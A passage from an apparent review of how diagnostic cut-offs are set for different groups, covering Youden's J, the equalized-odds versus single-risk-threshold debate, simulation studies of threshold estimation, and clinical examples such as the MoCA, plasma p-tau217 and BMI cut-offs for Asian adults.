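The group J thresholds have an equalized odds gap of zero, compared with 0.19 for the shared threshold, but they treat people with the same risk differently. Of two people who each have a 12% risk, the one from the low-prevalence group tests positive and the one from the high-prevalence group tests negative. Someone in the high-prevalence group with a 19% risk is not followed up, while someone in the low-prevalence group with a 6% risk is.

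A threshold of 10% is right if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The group J thresholds would be right if a miss were 19 times as bad in the low-prevalence group and 4 times as bad in the high-prevalence group. Switching to them from the shared threshold would catch about 5 more cases per 1,000 in the low-prevalence group but raise 70 more false alarms, or 13 for each extra case caught. In the high-prevalence group, it would avoid 94 false alarms but miss 16 more cases, or 6 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. If a miss is as bad as nine false alarms, the switch does more harm than good in both groups, because it adds more than nine false alarms per extra case caught in the first and avoids fewer than nine per extra miss in the second.

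The oncologist in Smits's example would face the same problem. If 20% of the men at a clinic and 5% of the women had lung cancer, using a separate J threshold for each sex would mean treating one missed cancer as equally bad as 19 false alarms among women but 4 among men.

The pooled J threshold is little better, because it equals the prevalence in the whole sample. It is 12.5% risk with equal numbers from the two groups, but would be 6.5% if only one person in ten came from the high-prevalence group. A change in who attends the clinic would therefore move the threshold for everybody, even if no individual's risk had changed.

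Different J thresholds alone don't show whether a difference in scores between groups reflects a real difference in risk. Take groups A and B again, with B scoring half a point higher, and suppose that 10% of group A have the condition. If 10% of group B also have it, the shift is misleading, and the same score indicates a lower risk in B. If 23% of group B have it, the shift is what an accurate score would show, and a given score indicates the same risk in both groups. Sensitivity, specificity, the ROC curves and the J thresholds are the same in both cases. Hardt and colleagues construct an example of the accurate kind, in which one group's scores are higher because its true rate is higher. So a researcher who finds two different J thresholds has to look at the prevalence in each group, or at how often people with a given score have the condition, before deciding whether separate thresholds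 would correct the score or distort it.

### Why unequal prevalence forces a choice

In the prevalence example, the shared threshold led to unequal error rates, and the group J thresholds led to unequal predictive values. This is a matter of arithmetic. For every person tested there are P × sensitivity true positives and (1 − P) × false positive rate false alarms, where P is the prevalence. The positive predictive value (PPV) fixes the ratio of false alarms to true positives at (1 − PPV)/PPV. Rearranging gives an identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses to analyse COMPAS:

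false positive rate = P/(1 − P) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

If two groups have the same PPV and the same sensitivity, their false positive rates must be proportional to P/(1 − P), where P is prevalence. The false positive rate must therefore be 4.75 times as high in a group with 20% prevalence as in one with 5%. If the groups instead have the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate, their PPVs must differ, which is why the PPVs at the groups' J thresholds were 22% and 57%. All three measures can match only if prevalence is equal or the test produces no false positives.

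The identity explains how ProPublica and Northpointe could both report correct figures in their dispute over the risk tool COMPAS. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally likely to be right for black and for white defendants. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found that COMPAS had roughly equal predictive values at the cut-offs in dispute. The reoffending rate was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white ones, which makes P/(1 − P) 1.6 times as high for black defendants. With equal predictive values, the false positive rate would have been 1.6 times as high among black defendants even if the tool had flagged the same share of reoffenders in both groups. It flagged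 a larger share of black reoffenders, which widened the gap. No cut-off that kept the predictive values equal could have equalised both error rates.

The conflict exists in the scores themselves, before any threshold is chosen. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, the average score among cases is the same in every group, and the average score among non-cases is the same in every group. They prove that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal prevalence or the score predicts perfectly.

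A short calculation shows why. Let a be the average score of cases and b the average score of non-cases, the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its prevalence, so

P × a + (1 − P) × b = P, which rearranges to P/(1 − P) = b/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so the prevalence must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (a = 1 and b = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues also show that if scores nearly meet the three conditions, either the groups have nearly equal prevalence or the predictor is nearly perfect. They do not recommend which condition to give up.

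### The argument for equal error rates

Under Hardt and colleagues' criterion, a person's group may affect a decision only through their true outcome, so two people who would both repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one. Chouldechova explains the consequences of unequal error rates when a positive result brings a penalty. At the shared 10% threshold above, the false positive rates are 28% and 8% (19 points apart before rounding). If a high-risk label adds 12 months to a sentence, people who would never have reoffended serve on average 2.3 months longer in the high-prevalence group, even though the risk scores are calibrated.

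Hardt and colleagues adjust only the thresholds, not the model. If the groups share an ROC curve, one threshold per group is enough, as for groups A and B. If the curves differ, single thresholds can give the groups the same two error rates only where the curves cross, and that point may be useless. Hardt and colleagues therefore randomise, giving a group two thresholds. People above the upper one test positive, people below the lower one test negative, and a coin toss, possibly weighted, decides for everyone in between. This makes every point between the diagonal and the curve attainable, so the best equal error rates lie along whichever group's curve is lower.

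At the threshold that maximizes J for group C, sensitivity and specificity are both 69%. A hospital could give group A the same rates by setting two thresholds for A, at −0.27 and 2.27, and tossing a fair coin for everybody in between, who make up 59% of the group. This would reduce the equalized odds gap to zero, but the test would miss 31 instead of 16 of every 100 cases in group A, and nobody in group C would be better off.

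Equal opportunity, a milder criterion, requires only that people with the favourable outcome, such as those who would repay a loan, have the same chance of a favourable decision in every group. One threshold per group can always achieve this without coin tosses. Hardt and colleagues, who also define this criterion, compare the options using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for a lender who breaks even on applicants with an 18% chance of default. Profit is highest when each group's cut-off is the score at which 18% of its members default. A single cut-off for everybody earns 99.3% of that maximum, equal opportunity 92.8% and equalized odds 80.2%.

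Hardt and colleagues regard the lender's loss as useful. If equal error rates cost the lender money, it has a reason to collect better data on the people whose behaviour it predicts worst, whereas under a profit-maximising rule those people get worse treatment. This is a good argument about lenders, but it carries over poorly to medicine, where the 15 extra missed cases per 100 would fall on group A's patients, who cannot improve the test. Hardt and colleagues also recommend better features and more data before any adjustment of thresholds, and they treat unequal error rates as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness.

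### The argument for one threshold on risk

Corbett-Davies and colleagues take the opposing view, which starts from the individual patient, and use diabetes screening as an example. A blood test takes some time and causes some discomfort, and early treatment helps if the patient has diabetes. If the benefit of treatment is 50 times the burden of the test, testing is worthwhile for everyone with a risk above 2%. This calculation does not depend on the patient's group, and as long as there are enough tests, what is best for each person is also best for the population.

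Error rates still differ between groups when the same risk threshold applies to everyone. Using a national health survey of about 15,000 American adults, Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimate that 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans have diabetes. They apply a screening threshold of 1.5% risk, which comes from earlier research based on national recommendations. It selects 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans, with false positive rates of 79% and 67%. Selecting 75% of each group would require thresholds of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans would then miss a test that was in their interest, and some white Americans would be tested when it was not in theirs.

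Groups judged by the same threshold can have different error rates, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues attribute to what economists call inframarginality. The decision rule concerns people close to the threshold, while an error rate averages over everyone on one side of it, including people far away. If more people in one group have risks well above the threshold, that group will have a higher false positive rate even though the rule is the same. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every pair of risk distributions, the threshold that is best for each person gives the groups unequal false positive rates.

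Separate J thresholds would do much worse than either option in this example. On a calibrated risk scale, they would be 11% for Asian Americans and 9% for white Americans, six to seven times the recommended 1.5%. Using them would mean treating a missed case as about 8 times as bad as a false alarm for Asian Americans and 10 times as bad for white Americans, while the 1.5% threshold implies about 66 times.

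Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) test the argument in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, using American insurance claims and models that predict ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke. Doctors use such predictions to decide who should take statins, at guideline thresholds of 7.5% and 20%. The paper measures results by net benefit, which is the number of true positives minus t/(1 − t) times the number of false positives, all divided by the number of people, where t is the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, each false positive counts one-ninth as much as a true positive.

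In the prevalence example, if a miss is as bad as nine false alarms, both groups are worse off with separate J thresholds than with the shared 10% threshold. Net benefit falls from 28 to 25 per 1,000 people in the low-prevalence group and from 159 to 154 in the high-prevalence group.

Pfohl and colleagues trained models with increasingly heavy penalties for violating equalized odds across racial and ethnic groups. In the model without a penalty, sensitivity and the false positive rate were both highest among Black patients and lowest among Asian patients, in line with how often each group had heart attacks and strokes. Heavy penalties made these rates more similar across groups but reduced net benefit in every group at both thresholds. Light penalties reduced it little or not at all, and at the 20% threshold they may have raised it slightly because they happened to improve calibration. Once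 the researchers corrected the thresholds for miscalibration, no penalised model did better than the one without a penalty.

This is good evidence of how much net benefit is lost by equalizing error rates in one large dataset. It cannot show that the loss is too large, because net benefit assumes that benefits and harms are all that matter and that they weigh the same in every group. The calculation also assumes that statins cut every patient's risk by the same proportion, 27.5%.

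Ordinary net benefit has a further weakness when the aim is to compare groups. It is zero for every group if nobody gets treatment, although doing nothing hurts a group with high prevalence more. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, therefore add the prevalence back in:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − P + λ × net benefit

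Here λ is the share of the harm that treatment prevents. A group scores 1 if nobody in it has the condition and 0 if everybody has it and nobody gets treatment. The aim is to raise the worst-off group's score without lowering any other group's.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tested a model on 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The model refers people to a diabetes prevention programme if their five-year risk is above 15%. Without any programme, subgroup net benefit was 9,801 per 10,000 in the white group and 9,380 in the Asian group. With the model it rose to 9,808 and 9,435, so the gap narrowed by 48 under a single threshold. Leaving ethnicity out of the model removed 32 of the Asian group's 55-point gain, because the model then underestimated its members' risk. Referring a random 5% of people narrowed the gap by 25 but made every group worse off. A smaller gap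 is therefore a poor goal in itself, and Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues criticize equalized odds for the same reason.

### What decides between them

Neither the argument for equal error rates nor the argument for cost-based thresholds leads to a separate J threshold for each group. Hardt and colleagues would choose the least costly thresholds among those that give the groups equal error rates, and the J point is only one of the candidates. Their opponents would set thresholds directly from the ratio of the cost of a false negative to the cost of a false positive. Group J thresholds equalize error rates when the groups share an ROC curve, and they match the cost-based thresholds when this ratio equals (1 − P)/P in each group, where P is the group's prevalence.

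The case for a single threshold depends on the score being calibrated in every group, which is often untrue. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that a diabetes model that leaves out race underestimates risk in Asian patients and overestimates it in white patients. A cut-off of 1.5% on the model's score then corresponds to an actual risk of 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. To apply the same risk threshold to every group, one has to recalibrate the model or use different score cut-offs for different groups.

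The case for using the same risk threshold in every group also depends on errors being equally harmful in each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in the earlier version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, state this assumption and when it fails. For example, detaining black defendants might do more social harm than detaining white defendants, which could justify a higher threshold for detaining black defendants. In medicine, a false alarm that leads to surgery is more dangerous for a frail patient. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm for most people, but a false alarm does twice the usual harm to one group, the threshold should be 10% for most people and 2/11, or 18%, for that group. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues likewise allow the threshold and the effect of treatment to vary by group. These are sound reasons for different risk thresholds, but the size of the difference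 depends on how harmful the errors are, not on prevalence, which sets the J threshold.

Both sides need reliable records of who had the condition. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that police arrest black Americans more often than white Americans for the same minor drug offences, so a model that predicts arrests will overstate black defendants' risk of offending. They note that researchers often predict arrests for violent crime instead, where they believe the bias is smaller. Hardt and colleagues give the same warning about their own method, since error rates are only as reliable as the recorded outcomes used to calculate them.

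Missed diagnoses distort a fixed risk threshold but not the J threshold. Suppose doctors have diagnosed a random half of the cases in the group with 20% prevalence. A model trained on the records will report half of each person's true risk, so a 10% threshold is really a 20% threshold. It misses 32 cases per 1,000 instead of 16, and a calibration check against the same records would not detect the error. The J threshold still flags the same people, because counting undiagnosed cases as non-cases pulls the measured false positive rate towards the sensitivity. This shrinks J by the same proportion, one ninth, at every threshold, so J peaks in the same place. The measured sensitivity is correct, so a rule that equalises sensitivity would also be unaffected.

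An advantage of J is that randomly missed diagnoses don't shift its threshold, but diagnoses are rarely missed at random. If doctors mostly overlook mild cases with low scores, the recorded cases score higher than cases in general, so the measured sensitivity is too high. A group whose doctors overlook more mild cases therefore ends up with a higher J threshold than it should have.

Finally, a single risk threshold serves everybody best only if there is enough treatment for everybody above it. When places are scarce, giving one to one person denies it to another, and calculations about individual patients can't settle who should have it. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues studied this for lung cancer screening, using data on 480,488 people from UK Biobank and a threshold of 1.5% risk over six years. Without a limit, their models would select just under 5% of people for a scan. They then capped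 the number at 3% and tried different thresholds for the most deprived fifth of the population and for everybody else. Among the combinations worth considering, the choice changed the benefit to the most deprived fifth by up to 4.2 per 10,000 people and the benefit to the whole population by only 0.8. A health service could reasonably accept that small overall loss to help the most deprived people, which would require a lower threshold for them.

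## Simulation studies of how reliably the J threshold can be estimated

The examples so far specify the whole distribution of scores, so their J thresholds are exact. Researchers have only a sample of patients, and the threshold with the largest J in the sample rarely has the largest J in the population. The error can be big enough to make two identical groups appear to need different thresholds.

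### A flat peak

J peaks at a threshold of 1.0 in group A, where non-cases average 0 and cases average 2. J hardly changes near the peak, although sensitivity and specificity change a lot.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 89% | 77% | 0.668 |
| 1.0 | 84% | 84% | 0.683 |
| 1.25 | 77% | 89% | 0.668 |
| 1.5 | 69% | 93% | 0.625 |

Raising the threshold from 1.0 to 1.25 lowers J by only 0.015 but increases missed cases from 16 to 23 in every 100. Near the peak of J, the gain in specificity almost cancels the loss in sensitivity, so J falls with the square of the distance from the peak, while sensitivity falls roughly in proportion to that distance.

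Suppose a sample from group A has 100 cases and 100 non-cases. On average, about seven of the cases and five of the non-cases score between 1.0 and 1.25. If the sample has more non-cases than cases in that range, its J is higher at 1.25 than at 1.0. This happens in more than a quarter of samples of this size, and in about 8% of samples with 1,000 cases and 1,000 non-cases.

J has a flatter peak for weaker tests. Hwang, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Finding the Optimal Threshold of a Parametric ROC Curve*, calculate how the best threshold moves when sensitivity and specificity have different weights. For group A's scores, changing the weights from equal to 60:40 in favour of specificity moves the threshold from 1.0 to 1.2. If the cases' mean score is 0.5 instead of 2, the same change moves the threshold from 0.25 to 1.06, and sensitivity drops from 60% to 29%. Chance differences in a sample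 can tilt the J curve much as a change of weights does.

### Four ways to estimate the threshold

Most researchers estimate the threshold from the raw data by calculating J at every score in the sample and choosing the score where J is highest. Sometimes they place the threshold halfway between that score and the next one up. The estimate depends heavily on the few patients who happen to score near the threshold.

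The normal method uses all the scores. It fits one bell curve to the cases and another to the non-cases, using each group's average and standard deviation, and puts the threshold where the curves cross. If the two standard deviations are equal, the threshold is the midpoint between the averages.

Many blood measurements have skewed distributions, which a bell curve fits badly. A researcher can transform the scores with the Box–Cox formula, (score^λ − 1)/λ, or take logarithms if λ is 0, using the same λ for cases and non-cases. The normal method then gives a threshold on the transformed scale, which the researcher converts back to the original scale. Kernel smoothing does not require choosing a shape for the distributions. It replaces each score with a small bump and adds the bumps into one smooth curve for cases and one for non-cases. The researcher then calculates the threshold from the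 two curves.

Fluss, Faraggi and Reiser (2005), in *Estimation of the Youden Index and its associated cutoff point*, found that the raw-data method performed worst overall. Kernel smoothing was generally the best way to estimate J, unless a transformation could make the data close to normal. No method was consistently best for estimating the threshold.

The disadvantage of using raw data is clear in group A. The table gives the standard deviation of the estimated threshold, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. The figures come from large-sample formulas, so they are rough for the smallest sample.

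| Cases | Non-cases | Raw data | Normal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

A researcher with 100 cases gains little by adding 800 more non-cases, because the small number of cases limits precision. Halving the error takes about eight times as much data with the raw-data method and four times as much with the normal method. The normal method does this well only because the scores in the example are normally distributed.

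### Choosing and testing on the same data

A study that chooses the J threshold and measures the test's accuracy on the same patients will usually overstate that accuracy. The highest J in a sample is partly due to chance, because it occurs at the threshold where that sample's cases happened to score high and its non-cases low. In group A, where the true sensitivity and specificity are both 84%, studies with 20 cases and 20 non-cases would on average report about 90% for each, and studies with 100 of each would report about 86%.

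Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*, simulated this optimism and looked for ways to reduce it. According to the subtitle of Hirschfeld and do Brasil's (2014) *A simulation study into the performance of "optimal" diagnostic thresholds*, "large" effect sizes are not enough, so even a test that separates cases from non-cases very well can have the problem.

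Both of these studies used invented distributions, but two later ones drew their samples from real patient data. Bhandari, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates of depression screening tools*, used data on 13,255 people who had completed the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale (EPDS), a questionnaire for new mothers. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, used data from 100 studies with 44,503 participants on the PHQ-9, a general depression questionnaire. Both teams treated their whole dataset as the population, drew 1,000 random samples of each size, and found the J threshold in each sample.

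| People in each sample | EPDS thresholds found | Samples that found the population's J threshold on the EPDS (11) | EPDS sensitivity overstated by | PHQ-9 sensitivity overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 to 17 | 30% | 6.5 points | 6.4 points |
| 200 | 6 to 16 | 35% | 4.2 points | 4.9 points |
| 500 | 6 to 14 | 53% | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 8 to 13 | 71% | 1.4 points | 1.8 points |

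The PHQ-9 thresholds varied even more. The J threshold in the full dataset was 8, but samples of 100 people gave thresholds from 2 to 21, and only 17% of them gave 8. Samples of 1,000 people gave thresholds from 5 to 11, and a third of them gave 8.

Average specificity stayed within about one percentage point of the true value in both studies. About 10% of the PHQ-9 participants had major depression, so a sample of 100 had around ten cases. Each case accounted for about ten points of sensitivity, while each non-case accounted for about one point of specificity. Lowering the threshold just enough to catch one or two more cases could therefore raise a sample's J substantially.

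Levis and colleagues also measured accuracy in the same samples at a threshold of 8, fixed in advance. The average error in sensitivity was less than one percentage point at every sample size. Because the patients were the same, this is strong evidence that choosing the threshold from the sample caused the optimism. Sensitivity was too high on average even in the samples whose J threshold was 8, because those samples had reached the right threshold partly through chance variation in their data.

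### Reducing the error

The simplest way to remove the optimism is to choose the threshold on some patients and measure accuracy on others, but this leaves fewer patients for choosing the threshold, which makes it noisier. Cross-validation uses the data more fully. The researcher splits the patients into, say, ten parts, chooses a threshold on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats until every part has been used for testing. The average result estimates how well the whole procedure works on new patients, but cross-validation doesn't make the threshold itself more precise.

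A researcher can report a confidence interval to show how uncertain the threshold is. To build one with the bootstrap, the researcher draws many new samples, with replacement, from the study's own patients and finds the J threshold in each. The interval spans the middle 95% of those thresholds. Thiele and Hirschfeld (2023), in *Confidence intervals and sample size planning for optimal cutpoints*, tested such intervals on samples of 30, 100 and 500 people. A 95% interval should contain the true threshold 95% of the time. With normal scores and the raw-data method, bootstrap intervals contained it 90% to 98% of the time. With the normal method and new samples drawn from the fitted bell curves, the figure was very close to 95%.

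In samples of 500 skewed scores, every method that assumed the scores were normal produced intervals that contained the true threshold less than half of the time. Larger samples made coverage worse because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. The most reliable method for skewed scores was to transform them and then use the ordinary bootstrap. The next most reliable was the bootstrap on the raw scores.

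Thiele and Hirschfeld also tested methods that need only the number of cases and non-cases and the average and standard deviation for each group. Most published studies report these, so a reader can work out an interval for a cut-off even if the study gives none. A hospital could use such intervals to check whether published cut-offs for men and women really differ.

Some other rules for choosing a threshold are more stable than J. *Comparison of methods of optimal cut-point selection for biomarkers in diagnostic medicine* includes a simulation with 50 cases and 50 non-cases whose scores had different spreads. The mean squared error of the threshold was 0.192 for J and 0.042 for the nearest-corner rule, which has a sharper optimum. But the two rules define different thresholds when the spreads are unequal, so the nearest-corner rule's lower error is little help if the J threshold is the one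 needed.

Levis and colleagues recommend that studies report accuracy at every cut-off, so that others can combine the results. They would base cut-offs for depression questionnaires on large meta-analyses or on several adequately sized studies. This is good advice for tests that many teams have studied, but harder to follow for a new AI model that only one hospital has tested.

### Own threshold or shared threshold in a small group

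A group's J threshold depends only on that group's patients, so it has all of these problems in a smaller sample. Suppose a study recruits 2,000 people, 10% of whom belong to group B, and 10% of each group has the condition. Only 20 of the 200 cases are in group B.

A pooled J threshold is more precise than one estimated from group B alone, but it is biased for group B if the two groups' scores differ. The table compares the typical error of these two thresholds for group B, measured from the group's true J threshold and including both bias and chance. Group A is nine times as large as group B throughout, and both thresholds are estimated with the raw-data method.

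| Group B scores higher by | Own threshold, 20 cases in B | Pooled threshold, 20 cases in B | Own threshold, 160 cases in B | Pooled threshold, 160 cases in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.46 |

With 20 cases in group B, a separate threshold is better only if the group's scores are more than about 0.3 standard deviations higher. With 160 cases, the difference only has to exceed about 0.15. The researcher must estimate this difference from the same small sample.

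Separate thresholds can also create a gap between groups. If two groups have identical score distributions, any shared threshold gives them the same sensitivity and specificity. But if each has 20 cases and 180 non-cases and gets its own J threshold, their sensitivities will differ by roughly eight or nine percentage points on average, by chance alone. This would probably go unnoticed in the study that chose the thresholds, because each threshold has the highest J in its own group's data.

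Published research on depression questionnaires shows how easily estimates of the best cut-off go wrong. Thiele and Hirschfeld cite a review in which 27 studies of the Beck Depression Inventory produced 17 different cut-offs, ranging from 7 to 27. The smallest study had six cases. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, in which the median number of cases was about 20. Three quarters of the studies that looked for the best cut-off found one that differed from the standard, and in 40% of those the researchers recommended it for their own population. Random samples from a single population produced differences just as large, although many researchers attribute such differences to the kind of people they studied.

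Levis and colleagues add that several large meta-analyses found no substantial differences in the accuracy of these questionnaires between kinds of participants. That does not rule out real differences on other tests, such as a blood measurement with different normal levels in men and women. Even for the PHQ-9, chance is not the only reason the best cut-off varies. It was 10 when studies compared the questionnaire with semi-structured interviews and 8 when they used fully structured ones. The ankle reinjury study, which set separate thresholds for men and women, also reported wide intervals.

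### Sharing information between groups

Regression is a compromise between using one pooled threshold and estimating a separate threshold for each group. The researcher models how scores depend on a patient's characteristics (covariates) and on whether the patient has the condition. The J threshold for any kind of patient is the score at which the modelled densities for cases and non-cases cross.

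In the study of 2,000 people, a simple model would set each person's expected score as the sum of a starting level, an amount for having the condition, and an amount for belonging to group B. The 1,800 people in group A help to estimate how much higher cases score than non-cases, and the 180 non-cases in group B help to estimate how much higher that group scores. The standard deviation of group B's estimated threshold falls to about 0.08, compared with 0.12 for the normal method on group B alone and 0.31 for the raw-data method.

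This gain depends on the condition raising scores by the same amount in both groups. In group C it raises them by only half as much as in group A. If group C took group B's place in the study, the same model would set its threshold at about 0.86 instead of the true J threshold of 0.5. Sensitivity would be 56% instead of 69%. The researcher could let the effect of the condition differ between groups, but then the estimate of the effect in the small group would again depend on its 20 cases alone, and the standard deviation of the estimated threshold would rise back to about 0.12.

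Other methods make fewer assumptions. Xu, Wang and Fang (2014), in *A model-free estimation for the covariate-adjusted Youden index*, estimate the threshold for each value of the covariate directly, without modelling the densities. Inácio de Carvalho, de Carvalho and Branscum (2017), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Covariate-Adjusted Estimation of the Youden Index*, let the distribution of scores change smoothly with a covariate such as age. Their model combines up to 20 regression curves each for cases and non-cases, with weights estimated from the data.

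One simulation study compared a flexible model with ordinary linear regression in four settings, using 100 or 200 cases and 100 or 200 non-cases. When scores were normally distributed and changed linearly, linear regression did best and the flexible model was only slightly less precise. In the other three settings, linear regression gave poor estimates that did not improve with more data, while the flexible model recovered the true thresholds. An older method based on kernel smoothing also recovered them, but usually with larger errors.

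Inácio de Carvalho and colleagues then applied the model to blood glucose after a meal, measured in 286 adults in Cairo, of whom 88 had diabetes. Ignoring age, the largest J was 0.66, at a threshold of 127 mg/dL (95% interval 118 to 142). When they allowed for age, the J threshold rose and the test became less accurate with age. The rise is plausible, since older people without diabetes may also be more resistant to insulin, but the evidence that age-specific thresholds are better is modest. It rests partly on the interval for the single threshold not lying entirely inside the band for the age-specific ones. Linear regression gave similar values of J at each age but different thresholds, as expected when J is nearly flat around its maximum.

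Age suits this approach because data on 50-year-olds provide information about 51-year-olds. Sex and ethnicity have no such neighbouring values. A model can share information between men and women only by assuming that something is the same for both, such as the spread of scores or the effect of the condition, and a small group may have too few cases to test that assumption.

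## Studies of medical tests with cut-offs set by sex, age or ethnicity

J is only one of the rules that doctors and researchers use to set cut-offs for different groups. Researchers have applied it to a short test of thinking skills, but the cut-offs for an Alzheimer's blood test come from fixed error rates, those for body mass index from the risk of diabetes, and those for troponin, a marker of heart damage, from the level that only 1% of healthy people exceed. The evidence is strongest for troponin, because ten Scottish hospitals introduced separate cut-offs for women and men in a randomised trial.

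### A memory test and years of schooling

The Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) tests memory, attention, language and other skills on a scale from 0 to 30, and people who score below the cut-off test positive for impairment. According to *Normative Data for the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) in Mexican Adults*, the original study compared 277 older adults who had mild Alzheimer-type dementia, mild cognitive impairment or neither. Its ROC analysis supported a cut-off of 26, with one point added to the scores of people with fewer than 12 years of education. Many later researchers have found 26 too high and the one-point correction too small.

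In Turkey, Kaya and colleagues proposed cut-offs of 18 for people with up to 5 years of education, 21 for 6 to 11 years and 23 for 12 years or more. *Relationship Between Cognitive Performance and Anthropometric Status, Dietary Diversity, and Diet Quality* applied these cut-offs to older adults. Someone with five years of schooling who scores 20 is normal by the Turkish rule, but tests positive by the original rule, even after the extra point raises the score to 21. Even the most educated Turkish group has a cut-off three points below the original, so schooling cannot account for the whole difference. Translation, the choice of healthy volunteers and the way doctors diagnosed mild impairment could all contribute. Chance could too, since cut-offs chosen from small samples vary widely.

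*Influence of Social and Demographic Factors on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment* reports separate ROC analyses for people with low, medium and high education in rural north-eastern Greece. Among the earlier studies it reviews, a Korean one counted scores of 22 or below as positive, and an Arabic-language one kept the original cut-off.

These cut-offs do not show why people with little schooling score lower. If this group also develops dementia more often, and does not just find the test harder, lower cut-offs would hide a real difference in risk.

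Thomann, Berres and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced diagnostic accuracy for neurocognitive disorders*, used J to revise the cut-off for the German version of the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, because the original cut-off had low specificity. They studied 283 healthy controls and 496 memory clinic patients, 447 of whom had a neurocognitive disorder. Because about nine in ten of the clinic's patients had a disorder, using J to set the threshold there amounts to counting a false alarm as about nine times as bad as a miss. Where only one person in ten is impaired, it amounts to counting a miss as about nine times as bad as a false alarm.

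*The Montreal Cognitive Assessment at the Framingham Heart Study* (Muller, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports normal scores by age and education for healthy middle-aged and older members of a large American cohort. A cut-off at a fixed percentile of such norms gives every age band the same specificity, but norms based only on healthy people do not show how many cases it will miss.

Sink, Craft and colleagues (2015), in *Montreal Cognitive Assessment and Modified Mini Mental State Examination in African Americans*, matched scores on the two tests in 530 people, all with type 2 diabetes. These data cannot provide a cut-off for Black Americans in general, because diabetes may itself affect thinking and comparing two screening tests does not show who was impaired.

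### An Alzheimer's blood test in different ethnic groups

Plasma p-tau217 is a form of the protein tau that rises in the blood as amyloid plaques build up in the brain. Researchers usually check it against an amyloid PET scan, which shows the plaques directly and depends less on a doctor's judgement than a diagnosis of mild impairment does.

*Comparison of plasma p‐tau217/Aβ42, p‐tau217, and Aβ42/Aβ40 biomarkers by race* describes cut-offs set on 289 people, 28% of them Black, and then checked on another 846, 12% of them Black. The same two cut-offs applied to everyone, one with 95% sensitivity and one with 95% specificity, and results in between counted as intermediate. The best marker was the ratio of p-tau217 to another protein, amyloid beta 42. It was right for 88% of Black participants and 91% of white participants (odds ratio 1.45, 95% interval 0.66 to 2.95). The study found no clear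 difference, but it could not rule out a large one because only about 100 people in the second sample were Black.

*Relationship between Plasma P-Tau217 and Amyloid PET* also supports using the same cut-off for all racial and ethnic groups. Its data come from A4, a trial in people with early Alzheimer's changes but no symptoms, and from the observational cohort LEARN. The relationship between p-tau217 and the amount of amyloid on the PET scan did not vary with race or ethnicity, although the subgroup of Black participants was again small.

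Piura, Lachner and colleagues (2026), in *Plasma p‐tau217 Performance for Detection of Alzheimer's Disease Neuropathology in Underrepresented Populations*, used a cut-off of 0.186 pg/mL, which identifies non-Hispanic white patients with both cognitive impairment and a positive scan. They tested it on Black and Latino volunteers with normal cognition, then derived a new cut-off from the volunteers' data. These volunteers differed from the original patients in health as well as ethnicity. In the sample of 846, people whom the blood test missed were much more likely to have normal cognition than people it classified correctly were. A cut-off that works poorly in healthy Black and Latino volunteers might therefore work just as poorly in healthy white ones. To isolate the effect of ethnicity, researchers would have to compare groups at the same stage of the disease.

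### Body mass index and diabetes in Asian populations

The main argument for a separate body mass index (BMI) cut-off for Asian adults is that the same BMI carries a different risk of diabetes in different ethnic groups. *Obesity and understudied minority children* reports that the American Diabetes Association advises doctors to consider testing all Asian American adults for diabetes from a BMI of 23, two points below the usual definition of overweight. *Prevalence of prediabetes and diabetes vary by ethnicity among U.S. Asian adults* supports this advice with records from one American healthcare system. Among people of healthy weight, diabetes or prediabetes was about three times as common in Asian women as in white women, and about twice as common in Asian men as in white men, even though the researchers used lower BMI limits for Asian adults.

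In the same records, diabetes was much more common in Filipino and South Asian adults than in Chinese adults, especially at lower weights, so one cut-off for all Asian Americans still groups together people with different risks. A World Health Organization expert consultation, summarised in *Type 2 diabetes in East Asians*, concluded that in Asian populations risk starts to rise at a BMI of anywhere from 22 to 25, and that the cut-off for high risk ranges from 26 to 31.

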